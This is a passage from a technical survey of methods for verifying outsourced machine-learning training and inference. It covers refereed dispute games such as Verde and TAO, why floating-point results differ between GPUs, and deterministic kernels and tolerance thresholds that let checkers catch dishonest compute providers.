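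The checkpoint hash from the first phase is the Merkle root of this list. The referee rebuilds the root from the list it received and compares it with the hash the provider committed to earlier. Without this check, a dishonest provider could claim a false result in the first phase and then send correct records in the second, and the referee would find no error.

The referee then goes down the two lists to the first pair of hashes that differ and asks both providers for the full record. There are three ways in which the records can differ:

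1. **The graph structure differs.** One provider has listed the wrong operator or connected it wrongly. The referee knows which model and training procedure the client ordered, so it can look up the right structure.
2. **An input hash differs.** If the input is part of the state before the step, such as a weight tensor, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that it belongs to the last agreed checkpoint. Only the true value has one. If the input comes from an earlier operator in the same step, the referee looks at that operator's record. The providers agree on all earlier records, so only one of the two claimed hashes can match.
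3. **An output hash differs.** The providers agree on the operator and its inputs but not on the result. The referee gets the input tensors, checks them against the agreed hashes, and runs the operator itself.

The referee has to do the operator's arithmetic only in the third case. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for example, one of the large matrices inside the layers has about 59 million weights, or 235 megabytes at 4 bytes each. Multiplying by this matrix once takes about a four-hundredth of the arithmetic in a training step. The model's largest multiplication, which produces the logits, takes about a fortieth. So the referee typically does about two orders of magnitude less work than rerunning one step would take, and far less again than rerunning the whole job.

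### An example: one skipped update

Suppose Alice and Bob each train the same model for 8,000 steps, with 20 checkpoints per level. Bob skips the optimizer update at step 5,273, so his weights don't change at that step, and all his later steps build on the wrong weights. His final result differs from Alice's.

The original checkpoints are 400 steps apart. The hashes match at step 5,200 and differ at step 5,600, so Alice and Bob rerun those 400 steps with a checkpoint every 20 steps. The new hashes match at step 5,260 and differ at step 5,280. They rerun those 20 steps, hashing after each one, and the hashes match after step 5,272 but differ after step 5,273. Finally, they rerun step 5,273 to write the operator records. Each has now rerun 421 steps, or 5.3% of the job.

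To support his claim, Bob has to leave out the update again in every rerun. If he first left it out by accident and his reruns are correct, they will not produce the hashes he committed to, and he will lose the dispute.

Bob computed the gradient correctly, so his records match Alice's throughout the forward and backward passes. They first differ at the update of a weight tensor. One weight in that tensor is w = 0.500, its gradient is g = 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.01. Under the simple rule, the new weight should be 0.500 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.498, but Bob still has 0.500.

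Bob can try to hide this in three ways. He could leave the update operator out of his record, but then the record's structure would not match the graph the client ordered. He could claim that the gradient was zero. Recomputing the update from his inputs would not expose him, since 0.500 − 0.01 × 0 = 0.500, but he has already agreed with Alice on the record of the operator that produced the gradient. That record contains the hash of the true gradient, which a zero would not match. Finally, he could list the right operator and inputs but give the old weights as the output. The referee would then run the update, get 0.498 and rule for Alice.

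If Bob had skipped the whole step to save computing time, he would have no honest records of the forward pass either, and the first difference would come earlier in the list.

### What the guarantee requires

Like all refereed delegation, Verde needs at least one honest provider. Conway and colleagues argue that this is a weak requirement. If each of ten parties is honest with probability one half, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%. This assumes that each party's honesty is independent of the others', but one fault or break-in at a shared data centre could corrupt all ten.

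The client also pays for the computation at least twice, even if there is no dispute, so a $10,000 fine-tuning job costs at least $20,000. RepOps raises the cost further because it runs more slowly than ordinary software.

Every provider needs the model, the training data and the random seeds. A company would have to reveal its secret weights to a second provider, and a hospital would have to share its patients' records with two providers. The referee may also see some of this material, since it needs the disputed operator's inputs to recompute the result. If the referee is a contract on a public blockchain, anyone can see those inputs.

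The original design has no payments or penalties, and it leaves open why the second provider would do the work if it could copy the first one's hashes. Hiding the hashes until both have committed prevents simple copying but not collusion. Verde's designers suggested Arbitrum's BoLD as a possible template for incentives. The payments that Kong and colleagues worked out for two profit-seeking providers also seem suitable, though they do not stop providers with a common owner from colluding.

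It is also unclear who should be the referee. An ordinary computer can easily run one operator, but a blockchain cannot. Zheng and colleagues estimated that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of whole numbers on Ethereum would use over 3 billion units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, while the limit for a whole block of transactions was 15 million. The Llama multiplication above takes about 120 times as many operations if the batch has 2,048 tokens, and uses floating-point numbers. Verde could break the operator down further, as Agatha does, but its designers left a version for Ethereum to future work.

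Gensyn suggests either a smart contract or a jury of verifiers as the referee. A jury could easily run the operator, but if it decides by majority, the client has to trust most of its members, which is the assumption refereed delegation was meant to avoid. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, so a referee would not need the same GPU as the providers.

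Even if all these conditions hold, the client learns only that the provider ran the agreed program. Gensyn acknowledges that Verde cannot verify whether a model's answer is true.

### Later versions

In Gensyn's later account of Verde, which the company now uses in its evaluation service Judge, providers commit to every training step and combine these commitments in a larger Merkle tree, so a single hash fixes the whole run in advance. As in BoLD, a cheating provider then cannot make up intermediate states during a dispute. But the provider has to hash every step of the original run, whereas the earlier design required hashes only at checkpoints. By the estimate above, hashing would take 48 seconds per step on one core for a model with 8 billion weights. Gensyn does not report how much this slows training.

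The other changes reduce the second provider's work. For inference, it checks the finished reply in one forward pass. For training, the first provider does the whole job and saves checkpoints, and the second reruns only one randomly chosen stretch between two of them. Gensyn argues that a rational provider will still be honest if the penalty for cheating is much larger than the payment for the job.

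For training, this gives up the original guarantee. If there are 20 stretches and Bob skips an update in one of them, the second provider has a 5% chance of checking the right one. With full duplication, an honest second provider would always catch him. Partial duplication is a random audit combined with a dispute game, so how well it deters cheating depends on the size of the penalty.

The project's most recent academic presentation is a poster, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), which won the Best Poster Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. The dispute game depends completely on the reproducibility emphasized in the title.

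Researchers disagree about whether providers can achieve bitwise identical reruns in practice. Su and colleagues argue that this is difficult in training software built for speed. Their system accepts small differences between gradients and checks randomly chosen stretches of the run, but it needs a committee with an honest majority. Yao and colleagues keep the dispute game over operators but require results to match only within a tolerance. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still listed which optimistic method suits training as an open research question.

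## Why honest runs differ and how to make them identical

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Computers therefore round almost every result of floating-point arithmetic, and the rounding error in a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 4 + 4 = 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Floating-point addition is thus not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

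Real formats have more digits but the same flaw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme case in which (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

Neural networks mostly use 32-bit numbers (FP32) or the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16, which keep only two or three significant digits. Software often adds in 32 bits and stores the result in 16, which can magnify a small difference. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders. The two FP32 sums differ only in the last bit, by about 0.000002. But one sum lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring FP16 values and the other lies just above, so they round to 23.375 and 23.390625, a difference 8,192 times larger.

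### From one bit to a different answer

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and a language model does hundreds of these multiplications for every token, so small rounding differences reach the logits. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so a rounding difference matters only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. If their logits are 14.02 and 14.00, reducing the gap by 0.03 reverses their order. The new token then becomes part of the model's input, so everything after it can change.

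Thinking Machines Lab sent the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then mixed with other traffic. The two replies to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

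Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often such near-ties occur. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits, and Δ the amount by which a change of GPU shifts that gap. The chance that a given token flips is then roughly

p = ½ · E[P(g < |Δ|)],

where E is the average over shifts, and the ½ is there because only a shift in one direction closes the gap. A reply of L tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L.

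For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below x was about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. The median shift in BF16 was 0.063. If ρ is 0.1 and every shift equals that median, the chance p that a given token flips is about 0.3%, and a 500-token reply has a 79% chance of diverging. Computing in FP32 reduced the median shift between two of the GPUs to 0.000018, which lowers the chance that a 500-token reply diverges to 0.045% under the same assumptions. The flip rate falls in proportion to the noise, so only exact equality eliminates flips entirely.

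Cooper and colleagues tested three small models on four sets of questions at temperature 0, using three types of GPU. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the questions got different replies on at least two of the GPUs.

In training, differences between honest runs feed back into the weights. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three GPU models, using the same random seed and software version and turning on every available deterministic setting. Its accuracy still ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

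### Races and repeatable differences

Some of these differences arise by chance, when software uses atomic additions. A GPU has thousands of cores, and with atomic additions each core adds its part of a sum to a shared total as soon as that part is ready. The hardware ensures that no part is lost, but the order of the additions varies unpredictably with memory delays and even the chip's temperature. Two runs on the same GPU can therefore give different results, and no practical record would let a checker repeat them.

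According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model normally uses no atomic additions when it processes text. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same GPU, gave the same bits every time. The main exceptions are some kernels (the GPU routines that carry out operators) for quantized weights, and the backward pass in training. Alternatives exist even there. One widely used version of the backward pass for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, avoids atomic additions but does 40% more arithmetic.

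Most differences between honest runs are repeatable. They come from conditions that the client does not see. The most important is batch size, the number of users' requests that the server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can do whole sums by itself. A small batch has too few sums to keep all the cores busy, so the software splits each sum between cores and adds the parts at the end, which changes the order of addition. A client's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

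The type of chip matters too. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran one prompt of 1,134 tokens ten times on each of seven GPU models. Every GPU reproduced its own results exactly. Two versions of Nvidia's A100 matched each other, and the H200 matched two versions of the H100, which is newer than the A100, but the A100 and H100 results differed. Their tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices, add numbers in an order fixed in hardware, and Nvidia has changed that order between generations. Chips from the same generation can also differ, as the A100 and the A40 did, though both are Ampere chips.

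Software updates can have the same effect. In Cankaya's tests, updating CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, but updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100.

The last common cause is how a provider splits a large model across several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every matrix multiplication and the GPUs then add their partial results, so the number of GPUs affects the rounding. Splitting the model by layers, so that each GPU holds complete layers and passes its results to the next, doesn't change the rounding.

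Some differences that look like rounding come from changes in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. Comparisons that ran past midnight showed differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of questions that would otherwise have matched. An auditor who re-runs yesterday's request without setting the date back could get a mismatch for the same reason.

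### What a false mismatch does to a protocol

Refereed delegation can fail if honest runs differ. Suppose Alice trains a model honestly on an H100, while Bob uses an A100 and cheats near the end of the job. The referee also has an A100. Alice's and Bob's results already differ in the last bits of the first large matrix multiplication, so the dispute game narrows to that multiplication. The referee recomputes it, gets Bob's numbers and rules against Alice. The referee never checks the step where Bob cheated, so the client accepts a false result even though one provider was honest.

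Gensyn's researchers assume that at most one of two conflicting records can be valid, so Verde's decision rule does not cover cases where two honest runs produce different records.

If a random audit takes a provider's stake whenever a re-run doesn't match, honest providers can lose their stakes too. Cooper and colleagues found that replies differed even on the same type of GPU, purely because the requests fell into different batches. In ten of their twelve combinations of model and question set, this affected between 6% and 25% of the paired runs. If 6% of honest re-runs differ, an honest provider that undergoes ten audits has a 46% chance of losing its stake at least once. At 25%, the chance is 94%. Larger penalties, the usual way to deter cheating, would drive honest providers away.

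A protocol can accept results that differ slightly, but its designers must then decide how much undetected cheating to tolerate within that margin. The remedies below are meant to make honest results exactly equal.

### Whole numbers and rounding logs

Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so every order gives the same sum as long as the total fits in the available bits. Fixed-point arithmetic therefore expresses every value as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Products must be rounded back to thousandths, but everyone gets the same answer if they all apply the same rounding rule at the same step.

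The drawback is a narrower range. A 32-bit whole number of thousandths covers values up to about 2.1 million, and anything below half a thousandth becomes zero. FP32 also uses 32 bits but covers values from about 10^−38 to 3 × 10^38. Training needs that range because gradients can be tiny. The client also gets the output of a converted model, which may differ from the output of the model it ordered. Agatha's quantized networks have the same limits.

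Srivastava and colleagues kept floating-point numbers and had the provider record how it rounded. Both the provider and the auditor compute each operation in 64 bits and then round the result to 32. Differences between GPUs first appear in the lowest of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes them, except when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

Rounding to whole numbers has the same problem. If the provider gets 6.501 and the auditor gets 6.499, they round to 7 and 6. The provider therefore logs that it rounded up, so the auditor also rounds up and gets 7. But copying the direction every time would create new mismatches. If the provider gets 7.001 and rounds down to 7, an auditor with 6.999 who also rounded down would get 6. So the provider logs a direction only when its result is far enough from the rounded value, in practice more than about a quarter of the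 distance between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. The method works as long as results on different GPUs never differ by more than a known bound.

With these logs, three different Nvidia GPUs produced exactly the same weights when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and when fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. Gensyn, which has a rival method, says that training GPT-2 this way takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal and produces 18 megabytes of log per step, or 180 gigabytes for 10,000 steps. Gensyn attributes this log size to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, but Srivastava and colleagues used the version with 117 million, so a model of today's size would presumably need much larger logs. Gensyn also objects that nothing guarantees the bound on the differences.

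### One order of addition on every chip

Gensyn's library, RepOps, makes every GPU add in the same order. A program for multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix has three nested loops. Two go through the rows and columns of the result, and the GPU can compute these entries in any order or all at once, because each entry is a separate sum. The innermost loop adds up the K products for one entry, and RepOps always does this from first to last. RepOps also supplies its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the cosine, which different libraries round differently.

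This leaves some cores idle, especially when the matrices are small. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than ordinary PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, in Gensyn's 2025 tests. The T4 is an older and smaller GPU than the A100.

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
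| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning) |

Gensyn's summary gives an overhead below 30% for large matrix multiplications, but the detailed benchmarks show about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. Refereed delegation multiplies the total work further, since two providers who each run the smaller Llama on an A100 with RepOps together do about 3.2 times the work of one ordinary run (2 × 1.58).

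The comparison also makes RepOps look better than it would against a typical commercial service, because both sides used FP32. Commercial services usually run models in 16 bits or fewer on tensor cores, which is much faster. RepOps supported only FP32 because GPUs follow that format's rules most consistently. It also worked only on a single GPU, which rules out training large models. Gensyn left multi-GPU runs to future work.

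Cooper and colleagues reduce the overhead with ReproFuse. It keeps the weights in BF16 in the GPU's main memory and converts them to FP32 only inside the kernel, so the GPU has half as much data to move. It avoids tensor cores and uses an FP32 instruction whose result the floating-point standard defines exactly. It splits long sums between cores, but the split depends only on the size of the matrices, and it adds the parts in a fixed order. It also does not tune its settings to the local machine. When Cooper and colleagues tuned for speed on three GPUs separately, the fastest settings were the same on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes.

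ReproFuse's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. They ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that computes in FP32 but doesn't fix the order of operations, though LayerCast is a slow baseline. ReproFuse also gives up the main advantage of an expensive GPU, and most layers ran faster on an L40S than on an H100.

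ReproFuse does not cover attention, and this changed one reply across all the tests. At one of 381,426 positions in a set of mathematics questions, the two highest logits were exactly tied on the H100 but differed by 0.0000038 on the other GPUs, and the H100 produced a different token. This level of agreement is probably good enough for a protocol that compares replies, but not for one that compares hashes of the logits, because the gap between the two highest logits on the H100 exactly matched the gap on the other GPUs at only 9.6% of positions.

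### Batch-invariant kernels and their disputed cost

If every provider and checker uses the same GPU model and software, as the inference service EigenAI requires, varying batch sizes are the main remaining reason honest runs differ. Thinking Machines Lab solved this in September 2025 with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses one configuration for all sizes. For attention, the software has to split long sums to stay fast, so the kernel fixes the length of the pieces instead of their number. For example, it always splits 1,000 items into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. When the lab tested these kernels with a prompt about Feynman, all 1,000 replies were identical.

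SGLang, a widely used serving program, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that also works above temperature 0, because each request has its own random seed. Published figures for the slowdown from batch invariance range from 20% to 63%, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Measured by | What it compares | Setting |
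| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 20% | Thinking Machines Lab | Speed lost by the matrix multiplication kernel against Nvidia's cuBLAS library | One operation |
| 61.5% | Calculated from times in Thinking Machines Lab's post | Extra time for a whole job: 42 seconds against 26 | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens |
| 34.35% | LMSYS | Average extra time over six tests, ranging from 24% to 46% | Qwen3-8B on an H200, 256 requests, replies of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens |
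| 24–36% | Gond and colleagues | Throughput lost in SGLang's deterministic mode | Llama 3.1 8B on H100s, 4,096 requests |
| 56% | Gond and colleagues | Throughput lost when one request in a batch of 11 needs a repeatable result | A small test of SGLang |
| 63% | Gond and colleagues | Peak speed lost by Thinking Machines Lab's kernel against cuBLAS | One operation from Llama 3.1 8B |

LMSYS quotes 61.5% as the slowdown reported in Thinking Machines Lab's post. The figure does not appear there, but it matches the two times. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) then calls it a throughput loss, but a job that takes 61.5% longer has only 38% lower throughput, since 26/42 is 0.62. Cankaya understates the loss by citing the 20% for a single kernel as the figure for the whole system.

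The main results are fairly close when put on the same scale. A throughput loss of 24–36% means that a job takes 32–56% longer, while LMSYS found an average increase of 34%. The two figures for the single kernel are much further apart, probably because Gond and colleagues used a different matrix shape and a GPU with newer features that the kernel does not use. A provider who adopted SGLang's mode in late 2025 could have expected jobs to take roughly a third to a half longer. Newer kernels may slow jobs less. According to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models.

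The same technique can help with training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run in which training and inference software gave bit-for-bit identical results for a model with 1.7 billion weights. LMSYS and the developers of the training program slime replaced the remaining operations that used atomic additions or an unpredictable order, then produced two reinforcement learning runs with identical curves.

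Batch invariance does not fix the other causes. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, results can still differ between tensor-parallel layouts when the kernels are batch-invariant. In 2025, SGLang's results were stable on one or two GPUs but not with larger layouts.

### LLM-42 and Vosti

Gond and colleagues, of Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, argue that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request to prevent mismatches that are rare for any single token. Their system, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens at full speed, then checks them by replaying the latest ones in fixed-size blocks. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so the replay gives the same result however busy the server is. The user receives the tokens that match. At the first mismatch,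 LLM-42 keeps the token from the replay, discards the rest of the block and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate values with those from the replay, so hidden differences cannot build up.

The replay is fast because the model can process known tokens in parallel. In the worst of eight workloads, LLM-42 discarded and recomputed 11% of the tokens. When only one of 11 requests required a repeatable result, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in normal operation and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode.

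This advantage is smaller under random audits because a provider does not know in advance which replies an auditor will choose, so every reply has to be repeatable. When every reply was made repeatable, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Like batch-invariant kernels, LLM-42 does not make different types of GPU produce identical results.

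Neither approach comes with a proof that the whole server is deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a server changes more than the batch size. The server may process a long prompt in pieces, reuse stored work from an earlier request, or process in one pass a text that it previously wrote token by token. The last case matters for auditing because a checker who already has the reply would like to process it in one pass.

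On Llama 3.1 8B, the batch-invariant mode of the serving program vLLM passed all 784 comparisons. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, with one common attention kernel, the same mode matched in only 5 of the 384 comparisons between writing a reply and re-reading it in one pass. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed on Gemma, and with one of its attention kernels it matched in only 3 of 384 such comparisons on Llama. An auditor who relied on either mode and checked replies by re-reading them this way would have wrongly flagged honest providers.

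Qin and colleagues call an inference system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and random state, run on the same model, hardware and software, always get identical logits and tokens up to the end of the shorter reply. They built Vosti, a server that meets this definition, and wrote a proof of this that a computer can check. One part of the proof shows that scheduling and caching never change what a request feeds into the kernels. Another shows that each kernel does the same operations in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

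Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It was 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes at writing replies, but slower at reading prompts. In a simulated session with software agents, it was also slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the normal modes of both vLLM and SGLang. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and it does not cover a change of either. It also does not show that the answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues note, a server that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

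### Recording the conditions instead of changing the software

All these methods change how the provider computes, and most slow the computation down. In a June 2026 study, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposes leaving the software unchanged and recording the conditions that affect rounding. The proposal is meant for agreements between rival states, in which one side would declare what its chips had computed and the other would choose some of those computations to repeat.

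Cankaya ran unmodified versions of two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia GPUs with no special settings for deterministic operation. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, with weights stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. To compare generated text fairly, Cankaya fed both runs the same tokens, so that one flipped token could not spoil the rest of the comparison. Repeated runs then gave exactly the same numbers, provided that the following stayed the same:

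1. the GPU model
2. the weights, in the exact format used
3. the way the provider divides the model between GPUs
4. the version of every piece of software, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every step

The first four rarely change while a server is running. The fifth adds one whole number per generated token. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference in any experiment. Some large models that activate only part of their weights for each token also gave exactly the same results when rerun, across several GPUs and with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

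Some models with weights stored as whole numbers were the exception. Kimi K2 Thinking gave different results from run to run, and so did Qwen3 8B in one quantized format. Cankaya traced this to atomic additions in the kernel that converts the weights back to floating point. Qwen3 8B gave identical results with a different kernel for the same format. A provider can therefore avoid the problem, but a protocol would have to prohibit the kernels that cause it.

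The simplest way to check a result is to re-run it on the same type of GPU. For checkers without one, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU on an ordinary processor. To match an A100's tensor core, for example, the program lines up eight products and a running total within a 26-bit window, cuts off whatever falls outside, and then adds them, exactly as the chip does. For functions such as the exponential, which the chip only approximates, the program looks up answers recorded from a real GPU, and the table for one function takes up 4 gigabytes. The program also needs a catalogue of which kernel Nvidia's library selects for each matrix size.

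The emulator has passed demanding tests, but almost all of them used single blocks of one small model, Qwen3 4B. At 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers in an attention block. It also matched feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, on four types of GPU. Cankaya tested the complete 36-layer model only on an A100 with texts of 32 and 250 tokens. On an H100 with 100 tokens, the emulator got 38% of the numbers from one matrix multiplication wrong because Nvidia's library had selected a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not imitate. The error disappeared at 250 tokens and above.

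The title's claim of no performance loss is nearly true for the provider, but the checker has to do more work. Reading a text in one pass generally gives different bits from writing it token by token, so a checker with a GPU has to repeat the slower token-by-token process. Gond and colleagues estimate that reading in one pass is 10 to 100 times as efficient. Cankaya calculates that about three server processors could recompute 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Imitating the GPU would require at least ten times as many processors, or 30 or more. A government or a large company could afford that, but the estimate is for a model far larger than any the emulator has run.

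The record may also need to contain more than Cankaya's list suggests. If a server reads new prompts and writes replies in the same step, as many do, the provider must record the length of every text in the batch and whether the server was reading or writing it. Qin and colleagues found a related problem with Gemma 3 4B. One popular attention kernel chooses its method partly by the length of the longest text in the batch, so two batches of the same size can round differently. A record that is incomplete or lists the wrong library version makes honest work look like fraud.

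Cankaya did not test training, where atomic additions are more common and GPUs constantly add up one another's gradients. Deterministic replacements exist for these operations, but a provider would have to use them from the start, because the order in which the cores finished can't be recovered afterwards.

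## Accepting results within a tolerance

Making honest runs agree bit for bit either slows the provider down or requires the checker to reproduce the provider's exact setup. The alternative is to accept any result that is close enough to a rerun. The provider can then keep its fast kernels, and the checker can use a different GPU. But someone has to decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

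TAO, a dispute game that Yao and colleagues presented at the EuroSys conference in April 2026, is the most developed protocol of this kind. Instead of a dispute game, other methods have a checker rerun the model and compare its own numbers with a short fingerprint of the provider's run or with the reply itself.

### Disputes without exact matches

When honest runs differ, an exact dispute game stops at the first harmless rounding difference. *Game of Coding* (2026) concludes that optimistic verification is ineffective when honest results are only approximately equal. TAO avoids stopping at harmless differences by looking for the first difference above a threshold, but using a threshold weakens the game's logic.

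Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and two parties hold the values 1.000 and 1.008 before a step that multiplies by 5. These inputs count as equal, but when both parties multiply correctly, they get 5.000 and 5.040, which count as different. In an exact game, equal inputs with different outputs would prove that somebody made a mistake, but here nobody did. The parties therefore have to compute the disputed step from one common input.

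Closeness is also not transitive. With a threshold of 1, for example, 0.0 is close to 0.8 and 0.8 is close to 1.6, but 0.0 and 1.6 are too far apart. A result can therefore pass when one honest machine checks it and fail when another does. A provider could also deviate a little at each of a thousand operators and end up far from the honest answer without exceeding the threshold at any single operator.

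Accepting results within a tolerance also makes hashes less useful. A hash can still prove which tensor a provider committed to, but it can't show whether two tensors are close, because changing one bit of a tensor changes its whole hash. The parties have to compare the tensors' values directly. For 2,048 tokens with 4,096 FP32 values each, that means sending 34 megabytes instead of a 32-byte hash.

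### How large an honest error can be

TAO uses two kinds of threshold, one calculated and one measured. The calculation starts from a property of standard floating-point arithmetic. If a computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store, one addition or multiplication in FP32 has a relative error of at most u = 2^−24, about 0.00000006. For a sum of n numbers x_1, ..., x_n, this gives

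|computed sum − true sum| ≤ γ · (|x_1| + ... + |x_n|), where γ = ku / (1 − ku) and k = n − 1.

No number passes through more than k additions, whatever order the additions are done in, so the bound covers every GPU that rounds in this way. For 4,097 numbers, k is 4,096, ku is 2^−12, and γ is about 0.000244. If the absolute values add up to 100, the computed sum can be off by up to 0.0244. This error can be large relative to the result when positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If the true sum is 2, for example, an error of 0.0244 is 1.2% of it.

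Real rounding errors also partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, replacing k with about 4√k gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. In the example, this replaces 4,096 with 256 and lowers the bound from 0.0244 to about 0.0015. Yao and colleagues prefer this probabilistic bound because the strict one leaves too much room for cheating. The 99.93% applies to each sum separately, and one operator can compute millions of sums, so the bound is not quite a guarantee. Two honest runs can also err in opposite directions and differ by up to twice the bound. Neither problem seems likely to matter much, because actual errors are usually far smaller than the bound.

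The assumption about rounding is more restrictive. Cankaya notes that Nvidia's tensor cores cut off excess digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. This can double the error of a single operation, and errors in the same direction cancel less. TAO's tests avoided the problem by running everything in FP32 with the tensor cores' reduced-precision mode switched off. A service that uses 16-bit formats on tensor cores would need different bounds.

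The model's owner sets the measured thresholds by running the model on sample inputs (50 per model in the tests) on several types of GPU. For each operator, the owner compares the outputs from every pair of GPUs value by value and records the size of the difference at fixed percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. The threshold at each percentile is the largest difference recorded there across all inputs and GPU pairs, tripled as a safety margin.

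Suppose that, for some operator, the median difference never exceeds 0.000001 and the largest difference is 0.00002. The thresholds are then 0.000003 for the median and 0.00006 for the maximum. A provider whose output has a median difference of 0.000004 fails, even if no single value is off by more than 0.00001. A limit on the maximum alone would have let this provider shift every value by a small amount.

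The factor of 3 also limits the problems that arise because closeness is not transitive. Suppose the output is a single number and all honest GPUs agree on it to within d, so the threshold is 3d. Every checker will accept a claim within 2d of one honest GPU's result, because it is within 3d of them all, and reject a claim more than 4d from one, because it is more than 3d from them all. The verdict can depend on who does the checking only when the claim is between 2d and 4d away, and an honest provider's result should not be that far from any checker's.

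Allen and colleagues, in a survey co-written by two of TAO's designers, say the key observation is that differences between honest runs of a single operator are predictable. This holds only for setups that the owner has measured. Differences on a new GPU or software version can exceed the old thresholds and start disputes between honest parties until somebody recalibrates. The client also has to trust the owner's thresholds or repeat the measurements, since an owner who colluded with a provider could publish loose thresholds.

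### From commitment to verdict

TAO works in four phases:

1. **Setup.** The model's owner converts the model into a graph of operators and publishes Merkle roots for the weights and the graph, together with the measured thresholds. Nobody can then change the thresholds during a dispute.
2. **Execution.** The provider runs the model with ordinary GPU kernels and commits to the input, the output and the setup. If nobody objects within the challenge window, the provider gets paid.
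3. **Search.** A challenger who has rerun the model and found a difference above the thresholds opens a dispute. The provider divides the operators into N consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger picks the first slice whose output exceeds the thresholds, and by doing so accepts the inputs to that slice. The provider divides it again, and this continues until one operator remains.
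4. **Verdict.** The challenger recomputes this operator from the agreed input. If any value falls outside the calculated bound, the provider must prove that its output lies within the bound, or lose. Otherwise, the challenger can call on a committee, whose members recompute the operator, compare the result with the measured thresholds and decide by majority vote.

TAO's tighter check depends on an honest majority of the committee, a much stronger assumption than the one honest provider that refereed delegation needs. If three of five committee members collude, they can approve a cheating provider's result or reject an honest one's. The calculated bound does not depend on the committee's honesty, but it is looser. A large committee would be practical, since each member runs only a single operator.

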